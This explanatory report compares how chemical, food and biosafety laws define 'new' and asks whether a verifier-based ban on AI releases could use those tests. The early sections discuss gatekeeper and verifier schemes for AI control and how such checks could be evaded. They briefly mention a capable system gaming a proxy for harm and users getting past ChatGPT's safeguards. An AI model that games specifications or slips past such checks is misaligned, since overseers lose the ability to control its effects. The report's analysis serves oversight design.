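# How laws define new chemicals, foods and organisms, and whether a ban on AI releases could use those definitions

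## Why a safety verifier would need a definition of "new"

Several laws regulate things because they are new, before anyone has shown them to be harmful. In the United States, a company that wants to make a chemical missing from a federal list must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency. In the European Union, nobody may sell a food without a history of consumption there until the European Commission authorises it. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty, gives countries a say before certain products of genetic engineering enter their territory for release into the environment. Each of these laws needs a workable test of newness, and regulators have been writing and defending such tests since the 1970s.

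The same kind of test is now relevant to artificial intelligence. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system cannot cause certain harms. The proof becomes very hard when the harm involves chemistry or biology, because nobody can compute what an arbitrary new molecule or organism will do. A release ban could avoid this difficulty by forbidding an AI system, or equipment it directs, from putting anything that counts as new into the environment or the market. A computer would then have to check for newness instead of harm. Whether that is easier depends on how "new" is defined.

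### Guaranteed safe AI

A release ban would be one rule inside a larger scheme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. It argues that when developers test a system by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, finding none proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper wants developers to supply a quantitative guarantee instead, such as a formal proof that the system will always meet a stated requirement, or an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

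Three components produce the guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks a proof, or a probability bound, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the simplest arrangement, the AI system proposes something (a piece of code, a plan, a design for a molecule), and nothing leaves the computer until the verifier has accepted the evidence that the proposal is safe. The AI system may remain as opaque as current ones are. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so a powerful, untrusted system can find the proof while people inspect only the checker, which may be a few hundred lines of code.

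A proof about a model holds in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. Anything that lets the verifier use a smaller and better-understood model is therefore very useful.

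The specification is also hard to write. In a rule such as "never harm a human", harm is vague at its edges, and whether an act harms someone may depend on remote facts. A measurable stand-in for harm can track it well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system treats the stand-in as its target. Among other options, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore discuss "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary for it. One strict example requires that the system have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. *Safety First*, an online essay, relays a more everyday example from Dalrymple. A person with no deep understanding of music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

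Such a limit also rules out some louder music that would do no damage. Every conservative specification has this drawback, and in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple accepts that the most likely failure is a system that does nothing.

### From harmful to new

Biology demands the most from the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a worked example of a system that screens and synthesises DNA, RNA and proteins. Its specification is to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those with uses that benefit health. Its whole world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". For each sequence, the AI system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

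Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, objects that nobody can build that world model. A sequence can do harm in many ways, such as by encoding a new virus or by being inserted into the DNA of a human cell. He argues that just predicting whether a given virus would make people ill would require physically simulating the virus and a whole human body over years of simulated time. For comparison, he points to a leading 2022 effort in which University of Illinois researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one stripped-down cell.

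Dickson's standard is too high for everyday purposes, since toxicologists make useful predictions without simulating a person. It is closer to right for a guarantee, because an adversary will look for a sequence that the predictor gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They would infer those facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. That yields a bound, but possibly one so loose that very little would pass.

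Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, agreed with Dickson that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a DNA sequence is harmful, and he put the burden of showing safety on whoever creates the system. He pointed out that anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy a synthesis machine that has no controls on what it makes, and that the smallpox genome is public. His proposal leaves the judgment of safety to a governing body, and the machines would make only sequences that the body has cryptographically signed as safe. The signature might come from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research. The mathematical proof would then have to show that the hardware will not make unsigned sequences and that it erases its cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it.

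The verifier needs to know less to check whether a sequence is on a signed list than to establish whether it is harmful. Harm depends on outcomes, so a verifier can establish it only with a model of bodies, ecosystems and human intentions, while checking the list requires only the output. The verifier still needs a model of the synthesiser, because the machine can make errors and the molecule in the tube may differ from the string in the file, but a model of one device is far smaller than a model of human disease. Dickson also objects that a buyer has no straightforward way to know that the machine on the bench is the machine described in the proof.

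If a ban permitted only what an authority had reviewed and put on a signed list, an AI-run factory could not make table salt until the authority had approved it. A simpler rule would permit whatever already exists and forbid releasing anything new. One reason for this rule is that people have lived with existing substances and organisms and have had a chance to notice the worst effects. Another is that one more batch of a familiar substance usually raises fewer unanswered questions than the first batch of an unfamiliar one. To apply the rule, the verifier would compare the thing in question with a record of what the world already contains.

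The shortcut loses a protection that Omohundro's signatures would have kept, because it does not cover known dangers such as the smallpox virus and asbestos. Strictly speaking, then, a ban on new things is not a conservative specification by itself, since complying with it does not guarantee safety. It would also need a list of known dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of this kind, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, among the tasks simple enough to attempt early. The ban on new things would cover dangers that nobody can list because nobody has encountered them yet.

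### Where the research programme stands

The best-known public programme in this field, Safeguarded AI, has since moved away from the plan into which a release ban would have fitted most naturally. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run it since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple's direction. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme would show that advanced AI can do economically useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the system proposes before anyone acts on it.

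ARIA changed course in late 2025. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency thought it better to broaden the programme's mathematical tools than to pay for specialised AI systems that could use them. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists the technical area for developing a general-purpose workflow as cancelled.

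A second thesis followed in May 2026 under a new director, Nora Ammann. The £18 million that the agency had set aside for fine-tuning machine-learning models now goes to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will work on making society more resilient instead. Its first application is cybersecurity. A longer list of possible applications includes bioreactor monitoring and vaccine supply chains, but not DNA synthesis or the release of chemicals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

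The retreat from the gatekeeper matters more for a release ban than the movement of money, because a gatekeeper could have applied one specification to everything a powerful system proposed. Without it, the ban would have to apply to particular machines and markets, such as synthesisers, chemical plants and seed suppliers, which governments already regulate one by one. Ammann also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. That audit would include any definition of "new".

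Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann proposes taking such a definition from chemical or biosafety law. The comparison with those laws is this report's own, not the programme's position.

### Four laws that turn on newness

There are four main regimes. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) and the EU's REACH regulation (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) cover industrial chemicals. The EU's Novel Food Regulation covers food. The Cartagena Protocol covers living modified organisms, which it defines as living organisms with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. The "trigger" in the table is the feature that brings a chemical, food or organism under the law.

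| Law | Year | What it regulates | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA | 1976 | Industrial chemicals in the US | Absence from the TSCA Inventory, a federal list of existing chemicals | The maker or importer gives at least 90 days' notice and, since 2016, waits for the agency's finding |
| REACH | 2006 | Chemicals made in or imported into the EU | One tonne or more a year per company; substances on an older inventory had extra time | The company registers the substance, with safety data |
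| Novel Food Regulation | 2015, replacing a law of 1997 | Foods and ingredients sold in the EU | No significant consumption in the EU before 15 May 1997, and membership of a listed category | The seller needs an authorisation |
| Cartagena Protocol | 2000 | Living modified organisms that cross borders | A novel genetic combination obtained through modern biotechnology | The importing country must consent before the first shipment for release into the environment |

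None of these laws permanently bans a thing merely because it is new. TSCA originally required a company to notify the regulator of its plans, and the company could go ahead when the notice period ended unless the regulator intervened. Where a law requires authorisation, as for novel foods, the seller cannot go ahead until the regulator approves. In both cases, newness only determines what officials examine. They make most of the judgement about harm during that examination, when they consider toxicity, exposure or allergic reactions.

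A release ban without a reviewer has no such stage, so the definition alone decides what is blocked. When a notice law wrongly classes a harmless chemical as new, a company loses some months and the cost of a filing. Under a ban, the same mistake keeps the chemical out. When the definition wrongly classes something new and dangerous as old, both the notice law and the ban let it through, but regulators usually have other powers to act later and a verifier would not. Adding a reviewer, as Omohundro does with his signing committee, turns the ban into an authorisation scheme. That is more workable, but the mathematical guarantee then covers only whether the machine follows the committee's decisions, and the committee can be wrong about what is safe.

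### A common form for the definitions

The laws differ a great deal in wording, but one schema fits them well enough to allow comparison. A thing x is new if no member of the baseline B is the same as x under the identity rule S, and x falls under no exemption E. In symbols:

New(x) ⇔ (there is no b in B such that S(x, b)) and x ∉ E

The baseline is the set of things the law treats as already existing. The identity rule decides whether x is the same as something in that set. Exemptions in law usually excuse a thing from duties but still call it new. The schema instead includes them in the definition, because a verifier only has to determine whether the release may proceed. For an inventory law, the trigger is absence from the baseline. The Cartagena Protocol adds a condition about technique, so the comparison matters only for organisms made in certain ways.

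For Omohundro's synthesiser, let B be the signed sequences, let S require a letter-for-letter match, and leave E empty. A machine can apply this definition perfectly, but it will reject a sequence that differs from a signed one by a single letter, even where the difference has no biological effect. If the drafters find this too strict and let S tolerate up to two substitutions, a signed sequence of 1,000 letters also admits about 4.5 million variants that nobody has reviewed. Exemptions can also let unreviewed sequences through. If E excused every sequence shorter than fifty letters, to help laboratories that order short fragments in bulk, a long unsigned sequence could be split into fragments that would each pass the check, and the machine would never check the whole sequence.

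## New as absent from an inventory: TSCA and REACH

Omohundro's synthesiser would check each sequence against a list of approved ones. American chemical law has also used a list for more than forty years, but that list records the chemicals companies have put into commerce, whether or not anyone has found them safe. Section 3(2) of TSCA defines a chemical substance as any organic or inorganic substance "of a particular molecular ...". Section 3(11) defines a new chemical substance as "any chemical substance which is not included in the chemical substance list" that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps, known as the TSCA Inventory.

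Under the second definition, a substance is new if it is not on EPA's list, regardless of when it was invented or whether it is dangerous. A compound that chemists described in 1890 is new if nobody ever reported it to EPA, while a compound that a company first made last year is an existing substance if EPA has since added it to the list.

The first definition also limits what can count as new, because it covers only elements and combinations that occur in nature or result from a chemical reaction. It excludes mixtures, so a company that blends two listed solvents does not make a new chemical if the solvents do not react. It also excludes pesticides, foods, drugs, cosmetics, medical devices, tobacco, nuclear material and ammunition, most of which have their own laws. Some of these exclusions depend on purpose. For example, TSCA covers a molecule that a company makes for use in paint, but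 not the same molecule made for use as a drug. A machine checking whether TSCA covers a molecule would therefore need information about its intended use as well as its structure.

### One substance from search to listing

EPA's notice of new chemical submissions for January 2026 (EPA, 2026) lists a substance from IGM Resins USA, case number P-26-0027, under the name methanone, 1,1′-(octylphosphinylidene)bis[1-(2,4,6-trimethylphenyl)-. It is a photoinitiator, a compound that makes inks, coatings and adhesives harden under light.

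A company in IGM's position first searches the public part of the Inventory, which anyone can download. It looks for the substance's systematic name or its CAS Registry Number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns. If the substance is listed, it counts as existing and needs no premanufacture notice.

If the search finds nothing, the substance may still be in the confidential part of the Inventory. Only EPA can search that part, and it does so only for a company that shows a genuine intention to make or import the substance. The company has to disclose the substance's exact identity, describe its research so far and explain what the substance is for. This condition stops competitors from using these requests to discover trade secrets.

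If EPA finds no match either, the company must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts production. The notice identifies the substance and describes its intended uses and the likely exposure of workers and others. It also includes any information the company already has about health and environmental effects. TSCA does not require a standard set of safety tests before filing.

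EPA received IGM's notice on 19 November 2025, so the 90 days ran to 17 February 2026. The agency may extend the period for good cause by up to another 90 days, in this case to 18 May, and companies can ask it to suspend the period. Before the period ends, EPA must make one of five determinations, without weighing costs. The U.S. Code specifies an action for each.

| EPA's determination | What follows |
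|---|---|
| The substance presents an unreasonable risk | EPA must limit or prohibit it, by rule or by order |
| Information is too thin for a reasoned evaluation | EPA must issue an order that limits or prohibits it |
| Information is too thin, and the substance may present an unreasonable risk | EPA must issue an order that limits or prohibits it |
| Production will be substantial, and so will release or human exposure | EPA must issue an order that limits or prohibits it |
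| The substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | EPA publishes the finding, and the company may start at once |

Most of the orders let the company go ahead under conditions, which may limit how it makes, uses or disposes of the substance, or require it to produce more data.

Two of the five determinations rest on a lack of information. TSCA therefore treats newness and lack of information as separate matters. EPA must review a substance if it is new, and must restrict it if too little is known about it. A release ban without a reviewer would remove this distinction by treating every new substance as though nobody knew anything about it, but chemists can often predict a good deal about a new molecule from its close relatives.

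If EPA misses its deadline, it must usually refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a determination. Once EPA has cleared the substance and the company has begun to make it, the company sends a notice of commencement and EPA adds the substance to the Inventory. J. J. Keller's *TSCA Inventory*, a compliance guide, explains that EPA adds a substance only after reviewing it and after a company has made or processed it for a commercial purpose that needs no exemption. Once listed, it is an existing substance for every company, including those that took no part in the review.

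A substance can therefore be in commerce for a short time while still missing from the baseline list. In January 2026 EPA received eight notices of commencement, each between 8 and 110 days after the start date the company gave.

### What the reviews decide

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* covers the period from June 2016, when Congress amended the law, to 1 April 2025. The table shows outcomes for notices, most of them premanufacture notices, in three fiscal years and over the whole period.

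| Outcome | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company may sell without restrictions | 267 | 20 | 40 | 777 |
| Company may sell with restrictions | 79 | 86 | 132 | 1,001 |
| Company may not sell, or not until it has supplied data | 2 | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Company withdrew the notice | 54 | 39 | 34 | 466 |
| Total completed | 402 | 145 | 216 | 2,267 |

About 1 per cent of completed cases end in outright refusal, and even that figure is too high, because a federal appeals court vacated nine of the ten refusals from 2024. Companies withdraw about one case in five. Some may do so because they expect a bad result, but the statistics do not include reasons.

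EPA cleared 66 per cent of completed cases without restrictions in 2019 and 14 per cent in 2023. The definition of a new chemical and the five determinations EPA could make were the same in both years. The mix of chemicals may have varied, but the drop is so large that much of the outcome probably depends on how officials read the evidence and how cautious their policy is. A ban on AI releases that copied the TSCA definition would not include that judgement.

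Reviews also take much longer than 90 days. EPA had 564 cases open on 1 April 2025, 427 of them notices and the rest applications for exemptions. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and Morrow, 2026) put the backlog at 571 on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. The American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis*, an undated count by the industry's trade association, found that 409 of 446 new chemicals under review had been waiting more than 90 days. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says the average review takes multiple years, although EPA took less than six months to decide some of the cases it received in fiscal 2025.

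This queue comes from about 500 submissions a year, nearly all from companies that thought the chemical was worth paying a fee and preparing a dossier for. An AI system that designed molecules could propose many more. If the ban relied on EPA-style review to let useful things through, the reviewers would become the bottleneck long before the verifier did.

### A baseline made by grandfathering

A law that regulates new things needs a list of existing ones when it takes effect. Without one, every chemical in the United States would have been new under TSCA. Congress therefore told EPA to compile a list of the chemicals that companies were already making or importing. J. J. Keller's *Historical notes* (2026) traces the first Inventory to reports that companies filed in 1978, covering substances in commerce since January 1975. EPA published the Inventory in 1979. A second version, from 1982,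 contained about 62,000 substances.

Almost all of these entered the list without any safety review. Lawyers call this grandfathering, which means the law treats everything in use before a cut-off date as existing, whether or not anyone has tested it. The list had to exist on the first day, and nobody could review tens of thousands of chemicals by then. A release ban would probably have to grandfather too, because its baseline would also be needed on the first day.

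By the July 2025 update, the Inventory had grown to 86,862 chemicals, of which 42,578 were active, according to EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory*. The substances listed in 1982 therefore still make up roughly seven in ten entries. EPA sorted the list into active and inactive entries after 2016, mainly from companies' reports of what they had made, imported or processed in the ten years to June 2016.

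Inactive chemicals still count as existing, so a company can reintroduce one without going through new-chemical review again. Since August 2019, EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Rule* has required the company to notify the agency first, and EPA then changes the chemical's label to active.

The argument from experience, that people have had time to notice the worst effects of what already exists, is much weaker for the 44,284 inactive entries. A company may have made one of them in small amounts in the 1970s and never again. Drafters of a release ban who relied on this argument could limit their baseline to the active entries. They would still not know how widely people had encountered a substance, because the active label means only that some company reported it.

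### A partly secret list

The public download has two tables. One gives the CAS number and systematic name of each substance whose identity is public. The other gives only an accession number and a generic name, which masks part of the structure, for each confidential substance. The exact identities are in the Master Inventory File, which EPA does not publish. According to EPA's *Now Available* (2025), the agency updates that file along with the public list.

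Generic names are often too vague to identify a substance. Of the 27 separate cases in the January 2026 notice, only six carry an exact chemical name. Four case numbers share the generic name "cobalt lithium manganese nickel oxide, metals", and an outsider cannot tell how the four materials differ. Three cases from the Cabot Corporation appear as "multi-walled carbon nanotubes". All eight substances that companies reported starting to make that month have generic names, so the public knows least about the newest additions to the baseline.

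The baseline includes both the public and confidential parts of the list, but an outsider can see only the public part. A substance listed there is certainly not new, but one missing from it may be new or may be in the confidential part.

If a verifier that decides what a machine may release checks only against P, it will block some existing substances but will never classify a new one as existing. This would mostly burden companies with trade secrets. An AI-run plant that made its owner's confidential compound would fail the check unless EPA confirmed that the compound was on the list.

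The secrecy is a bigger problem for outsiders trying to enforce the ban. Suppose a campaign group finds an unfamiliar compound in a river downstream from an AI-run factory. The group cannot show that the release broke the ban, because the compound might be in C. EPA could check, but its inquiry procedure is for people who intend to make the substance, and the group does not. An AI developer screening thousands of candidate molecules would have a related problem, since it could hardly claim a genuine intention to manufacture all of them.

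The confidential part of the TSCA Inventory may shrink. EPA has been moving identities into the public part as it reviews old claims, including several hundred in the update announced in its *Now Available* (2023). Under the 2016 amendments, most confidentiality claims also expire after ten years, and the first began to expire on 22 June 2026. A claim for a specific chemical identity generally expires ten years after the first approved claim that any company made for it since June 2016, according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). Companies can request extensions but must justify them. National Law Review's *EPA Releases List of Expiring CBI Claims under TSCA* (2026) reported that the first list of expiring claims covered 294 submissions in about five weeks, but many of those claims protect information other than identities. How much of the inventory becomes public will depend on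 how many extensions EPA grants.

### Europe's closed list, and why the EU dropped it

The European Community also began with an inventory but closed it permanently. The European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances (EINECS) covers just over 100,000 substances that were on the Community market between 1 January 1971 and 18 September 1981. Any substance first marketed after that counted as new.

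Under the rules of the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell 10 kilograms or more of such a substance a year had to notify a national authority and supply test results, with more tests as the volume rose. The substance then went on a second list, the European List of Notified Chemical Substances (ELINCS), but it still counted as new, and the next company that wanted to sell it had to file its own notification. In the United States, a substance stops being new for everyone as soon as it joins the Inventory.

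By 2001 the European Commission had decided that regulating old and new chemicals differently was a mistake. By its account, existing substances made up more than 99 per cent of the volume of chemicals on the market, yet they did not have to meet the testing requirements for new ones. Public authorities had to work out which existing substances were dangerous, and had selected only about 140 for full risk assessment. The difference in treatment also discouraged innovation, because a company that invented a safer replacement for an old solvent had to pay for tests that the old solvent had never undergone.

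REACH, in force since June 2007, replaced the split with a single duty. Any company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data, with more data required at higher tonnages. The relevant article is headed "No data, no market". Companies had extra time to register substances listed in EINECS, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018 that depended mainly on volume and hazard. Since the last deadline, the duty to register has depended little on when a substance first reached the market.

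The agency checks every registration dossier for completeness but examines only some in depth, so registration does not amount to approval. A company filing a new registration may normally start production after three weeks unless the agency objects. Each company has to register for itself, although companies that make the same substance normally share data and file jointly.

REACH has no baseline for newness. It requires registration based on the quantity a company makes, which is easy to check but almost useless as a definition of "new". A company that makes two tonnes of acetone a year has to register, but one that makes 900 kilograms of a previously unknown molecule does not.

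The European experience weakens part of the case for a release ban, because under the old rules regulators often had better data on new substances than on existing ones that people had lived with for decades. Long use reveals effects that are fast, severe and easy to trace, but is much less likely to reveal a small increase in a common cancer. The comparison has limits, because the Commission wanted to reduce the danger from all the chemicals on the market, and a list that exempted 99 per cent of the volume was a poor tool for that. A release ban aims only to stop AI systems from adding unfamiliar things to the world, so a closed list could work even if much of what is on it has never been properly tested.

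### Live lists and frozen lists

An inventory makes newness decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in a finite number of steps whether a substance is new. But someone must first settle when two chemicals count as the same, which is a separate and harder question. The program can then check the substance against the inventory's fewer than 90,000 entries, and if none match, the substance is new.

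Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, which means that anything missing from the record counts as false. If a company forgot to report a harmless substance in 1978, the ban blocks something old, but a wrongly added entry allows every machine that uses the list to release something new. The process for adding entries therefore needs more protection than the process for searching them.

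With a live list, the baseline depends on the date. If EPA only adds entries, anything that passes the check today will pass it later, and the set of forbidden substances can only shrink. So far it has shrunk slowly. EPA counted 86,405 chemicals on the Inventory in March 2020, and the total had risen by 457 by July 2025, or about 86 a year.

Each of those additions may permit more than EPA intended. Since 2016 the agency has let more substances onto the market with restrictions than without them. Once a restricted substance is on the Inventory, a program that checks only for membership will pass it for any use and in any amount. The public file flags substances under an order or a significant new use rule, but the flag does not include the terms of the order. A cautious verifier would therefore have to treat every flagged substance as unlisted.

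With a live list, the mathematical guarantee also depends on future policy. Before the 2016 amendments, EPA made risk determinations on only about 20 per cent of submissions and dropped the rest from further review, which left companies free to market those substances. A ban linked to the Inventory in those years would have allowed many substances that no official had examined in depth. The developer of an AI system could also widen the system's permissions by filing a notice for a molecule the system had designed and then starting production. That is acceptable only if the review is good, and the proof would not cover the quality of the review.

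A frozen list avoids these problems. The developer fixes a copy of the Inventory on a given date and the proof refers to that copy, so later federal decisions cannot loosen the ban. Anyone can check that the file is unchanged. But the copy goes out of date. If drafters had frozen the Inventory in 1982, their ban would now block about 25,000 substances, including some that companies have used for decades after an EPA review. Users would ask for exceptions, and every exception would again raise the question of who may add to the list.

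Drafters could also freeze the list but admit later entries after a waiting period, say ten years of production, and only if EPA had imposed no restrictions. This would preserve some of the argument from experience and stop a developer from getting its own new molecule onto the list within a few months. It would require records of production over time, which the active label does not provide.

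## When two chemicals count as the same substance

An inventory can be no more exact than its identity rule (S in the schema above). Drafters of chemical laws must decide, for example, whether a listed solvent with a slightly different trace impurity is still the same solvent.

TSCA's rule depends on the phrase "particular molecular identity", which the statute does not define. EPA has worked out its meaning in policy papers. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Policy and Guidance* lists papers on isotopes, mixtures, polymers, complex reaction products and nanoscale substances, among other subjects. EPA aims in these papers to give each substance on the Inventory a unique and unambiguous description. In practice, two substances are the same under TSCA if the same description fits both.

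### Substances with and without a structure

People who work with the Inventory sort substances into two classes. *TSCA Nomenclature Friend and Foe* (2023), a set of slides from the law firm Keller and Heckman, gives an example of each. A Class 1 substance has a definite structural diagram. The example is 2,6-dimethyl-3,5-heptanedione, in which every molecule has the same atoms joined in the same way. A Class 2 substance is complex, variable and hard to characterise, such as tall-oil pitch, the residue left after distilling an oily by-product of paper pulping. Regulators call such materials UVCBs, short for substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products or biological materials.

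A diagram largely settles the identity of a Class 1 substance, but the identity of a Class 2 substance depends on its name, and more than one name may seem to fit. A company is strictly liable for the name it uses, so an honest mistake can still break the law. But Keller and Heckman advise clients that where the naming rules are ambiguous, the correct name may have a better status under TSCA, and they report having seen this hundreds of times. A substance that looks new under one name may therefore be an existing one under another, and it can take a specialist to find out.

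### How composition determines the name in Europe

The European rules are easier to test because they include numbers. Industrial products are rarely pure, so REACH defines a substance to include impurities from manufacturing and any additive needed for stability, but not a solvent that can be removed without changing the rest. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023) then sorts substances by composition.

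| Typical composition by weight | Type of substance | Name |
|---|---|---|
| One main constituent at 80 per cent or more | Mono-constituent | The name of that constituent |
| Two or more main constituents, each at 10 per cent or more but below 80 | Multi-constituent | "Reaction mass of" the main constituents |
| Many constituents, or a composition that is largely unknown or hard to predict | UVCB | Usually the source and the manufacturing process |

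Xylene shows how the thresholds work. This common solvent has three forms, ortho, meta and para, which differ only in where two small groups sit on a ring of carbon atoms. Suppose a factory's product is typically 81 per cent o-xylene, 16 per cent m-xylene and 3 per cent p-xylene. It is named o-xylene, and the other two forms count as impurities. If the operator adjusts the distillation and the typical figures become 79, 18 and 3 per cent, the product becomes a "reaction mass of m-xylene and o-xylene". A registration for o-xylene does not normally cover that product, so a change of two percentage points can leave the company without a valid registration.

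The company can avoid this by showing that its product has the same hazards as ordinary o-xylene and similar physical properties. ECHA describes its thresholds as guidance and accepts deviations that a company can justify. Some discretion is unavoidable because the thresholds leave gaps. A product with 78 per cent of one constituent and three others at 8, 8 and 6 per cent has no constituent that reaches 80 per cent and only one above 10, so it fits neither of the first two rows.

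The thresholds also apply to typical concentrations. In one of ECHA's examples, the o-xylene content ranges from 65 to 90 per cent, but the substance is still o-xylene because its typical concentration is 85 per cent. A laboratory that tested a single drum and found 70 per cent would get the name wrong. To apply the rule, a verifier would need production records as well as a sample.

The 80 per cent rule also names a substance by its main constituent alone. Two products with 99 and 81 per cent of the same compound share a name, even if the second contains by-products that nobody has studied. ECHA requires companies to report impurities, normally from 1 per cent upwards, and at any concentration if they affect the hazard classification, but impurities do not change the name. If a release ban compared only names, an AI-run plant could release a product that was nearly one-fifth unfamiliar compounds,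 as long as they came from the manufacturing process.

Two liquids that a chemist could not tell apart by analysis can have different legal identities. Difluorobenzene, for example, has three isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A company that produces all three together in one reaction must register the result as a multi-constituent substance. If it makes the isomers separately and then blends them, the result is a mixture, and the company registers each isomer.

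The older European inventory, EINECS, instead covered a multi-constituent product if every constituent was listed, regardless of how the company made the product. This rule is easier to automate because a program only has to check each constituent, but it also allows any combination of listed substances.

### Substances named by where they come from

Where a substance came from and how it was made matter even more for UVCBs. The name usually gives the source and then the process, as in "Lavender, Lavandula hybrida, ext., acetylated", which means an extract of a lavender hybrid treated to add acetyl groups. A significant change in either will probably create a different substance in law. ECHA treats diglycerides from sunflower oil and diglycerides from soya oil as different substances, even where their compositions are similar.

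A company avoids this restriction if it can describe the same material as a multi-constituent substance. It may then change its raw material or process, provided the composition stays within the stated range. ECHA prefers this approach where the chemistry is well enough known, but it leaves borderline cases to the company, whose choice affects which later changes count as making a new substance.

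Two UVCBs can be different substances even if one contains everything in the other. "Amines, C12-18-alkyl, acetates" covers compounds with chains of 12 to 18 carbon atoms. A product with only the 12- to 14-carbon chains is a different substance. Similarly, erucic acid is a constituent of rape oil, but it is a separate substance once a company isolates it.

Petroleum streams are the largest group of UVCBs by volume. Crude oil varies by place of origin, and refiners aim for performance targets, such as a boiling range or viscosity, rather than a fixed composition. The names therefore describe the refinery process, the range of carbon numbers and the boiling range. Two streams with the same name can differ in chemistry because the same process can give different compositions at different refineries, and even within one refinery (Lai, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *The Next Frontier of Environmental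 Unknowns*).

ECHA's identity rules for enzymes and minerals take hazard into account. Enzyme concentrates from different microorganisms can count as the same substance if the enzymes have the same international classification number, but only if their hazardous properties do not differ significantly. A synthetic mineral counts as the same substance as its natural equivalent if its composition is similar and its toxicity profile is identical. These rules are sensible for a regulator, but a release ban that used them would lose its main advantage, because the verifier would have to judge toxicity to decide whether something was new.

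### Mirror images, salts and polymers

Some molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other. These are stereoisomers, variants that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, and they can affect the body differently. ECHA treats the two forms of 2-chloropropan-1-ol as different from each other and from an equal blend of both. If an entry does not specify a form, ECHA assumes the equal blend. A molecule with n stereocentres, the atoms around which the arrangement can vary, can have up to 2ⁿ forms, so one with five can have up to 32, each potentially a separate substance.

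A salt counts as a different substance from its acid and from the acid's other salts, so sodium benzoate, potassium benzoate and benzoic acid are three substances. A hydrate, which has water in its crystals, counts as the same substance as its dry form for registration. Hydrated and dry copper sulphate are therefore one substance, even though they have different CAS numbers. A program that matched CAS numbers would classify the hydrate as new if the list contained only the dry form, so it would need a separate rule for hydrates.

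Polymers are chains built from smaller molecules called monomers, and the chains in one batch vary in length. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Representation for Polymeric Substances* (1995) describes two ways of naming a polymer, by its monomers or by the structural unit that repeats along the chain. EPA tries to name each polymer as specifically as the submitting company's knowledge of its structure allows, so the listing depends partly on what the company knew when it filed.

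Under TSCA's two per cent rule, a company naming a polymer must include every monomer or other reactant that makes up more than 2 per cent of the polymer by weight, and may omit the rest. If the Inventory lists a polymer of styrene and butyl acrylate, a resin that also contains 1.8 per cent acrylic acid can use that listing. At 2.2 per cent, the company must name the acrylic acid, and the resin is new unless the Inventory has an entry for all three monomers. Some new polymers qualify for a separate exemption from the usual notice.

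A program can apply this rule easily if it has the recipe. But a name that lists monomers doesn't give their proportions or the length of the chains, so one entry can cover both a soft adhesive and a hard plastic. The rule also allows a listed polymer to contain a small amount of a completely new monomer. The drafters of a release ban would have to decide whether to accept 2 per cent of something unfamiliar in a product that a factory may make in thousands of tonnes.

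Changing the definition of a polymer can make existing substances count as new. EINECS left out polymers. When the European Community later tightened the definition, some materials stopped qualifying as polymers, and because they were not in EINECS, companies should in theory have notified them as new. Governments did not want to require this retrospectively, so the European Commission drew up a list of "no-longer polymers" that had been on the market between 1981 and 1993. A frozen list would have the same problem if anyone changed its rule for what counts as the same item.

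### The same substance at a smaller size

Particles a few nanometres across can behave differently from larger particles of the same material. They have far more surface area for their weight, and may reach parts of the body that larger particles do not. Regulators had to decide whether these differences made the particles a new substance.

EPA decided that size alone does not make a nanoscale material a new substance. Technology Law Source's *EPA explains nanoscale materials are not necessarily new chemical substances under TSCA* (2007) reported the reasoning from the agency's draft paper, which relied on the phrase "particular molecular identity". A nanoscale material is new only if its molecular identity differs from that of every chemical on the TSCA Inventory, so nanoscale titanium dioxide counts as the same substance as the white pigment in ordinary paint. EPA's *Nanotechnology under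 the Toxic Substances Control Act* dates the final paper to 28 January 2008.

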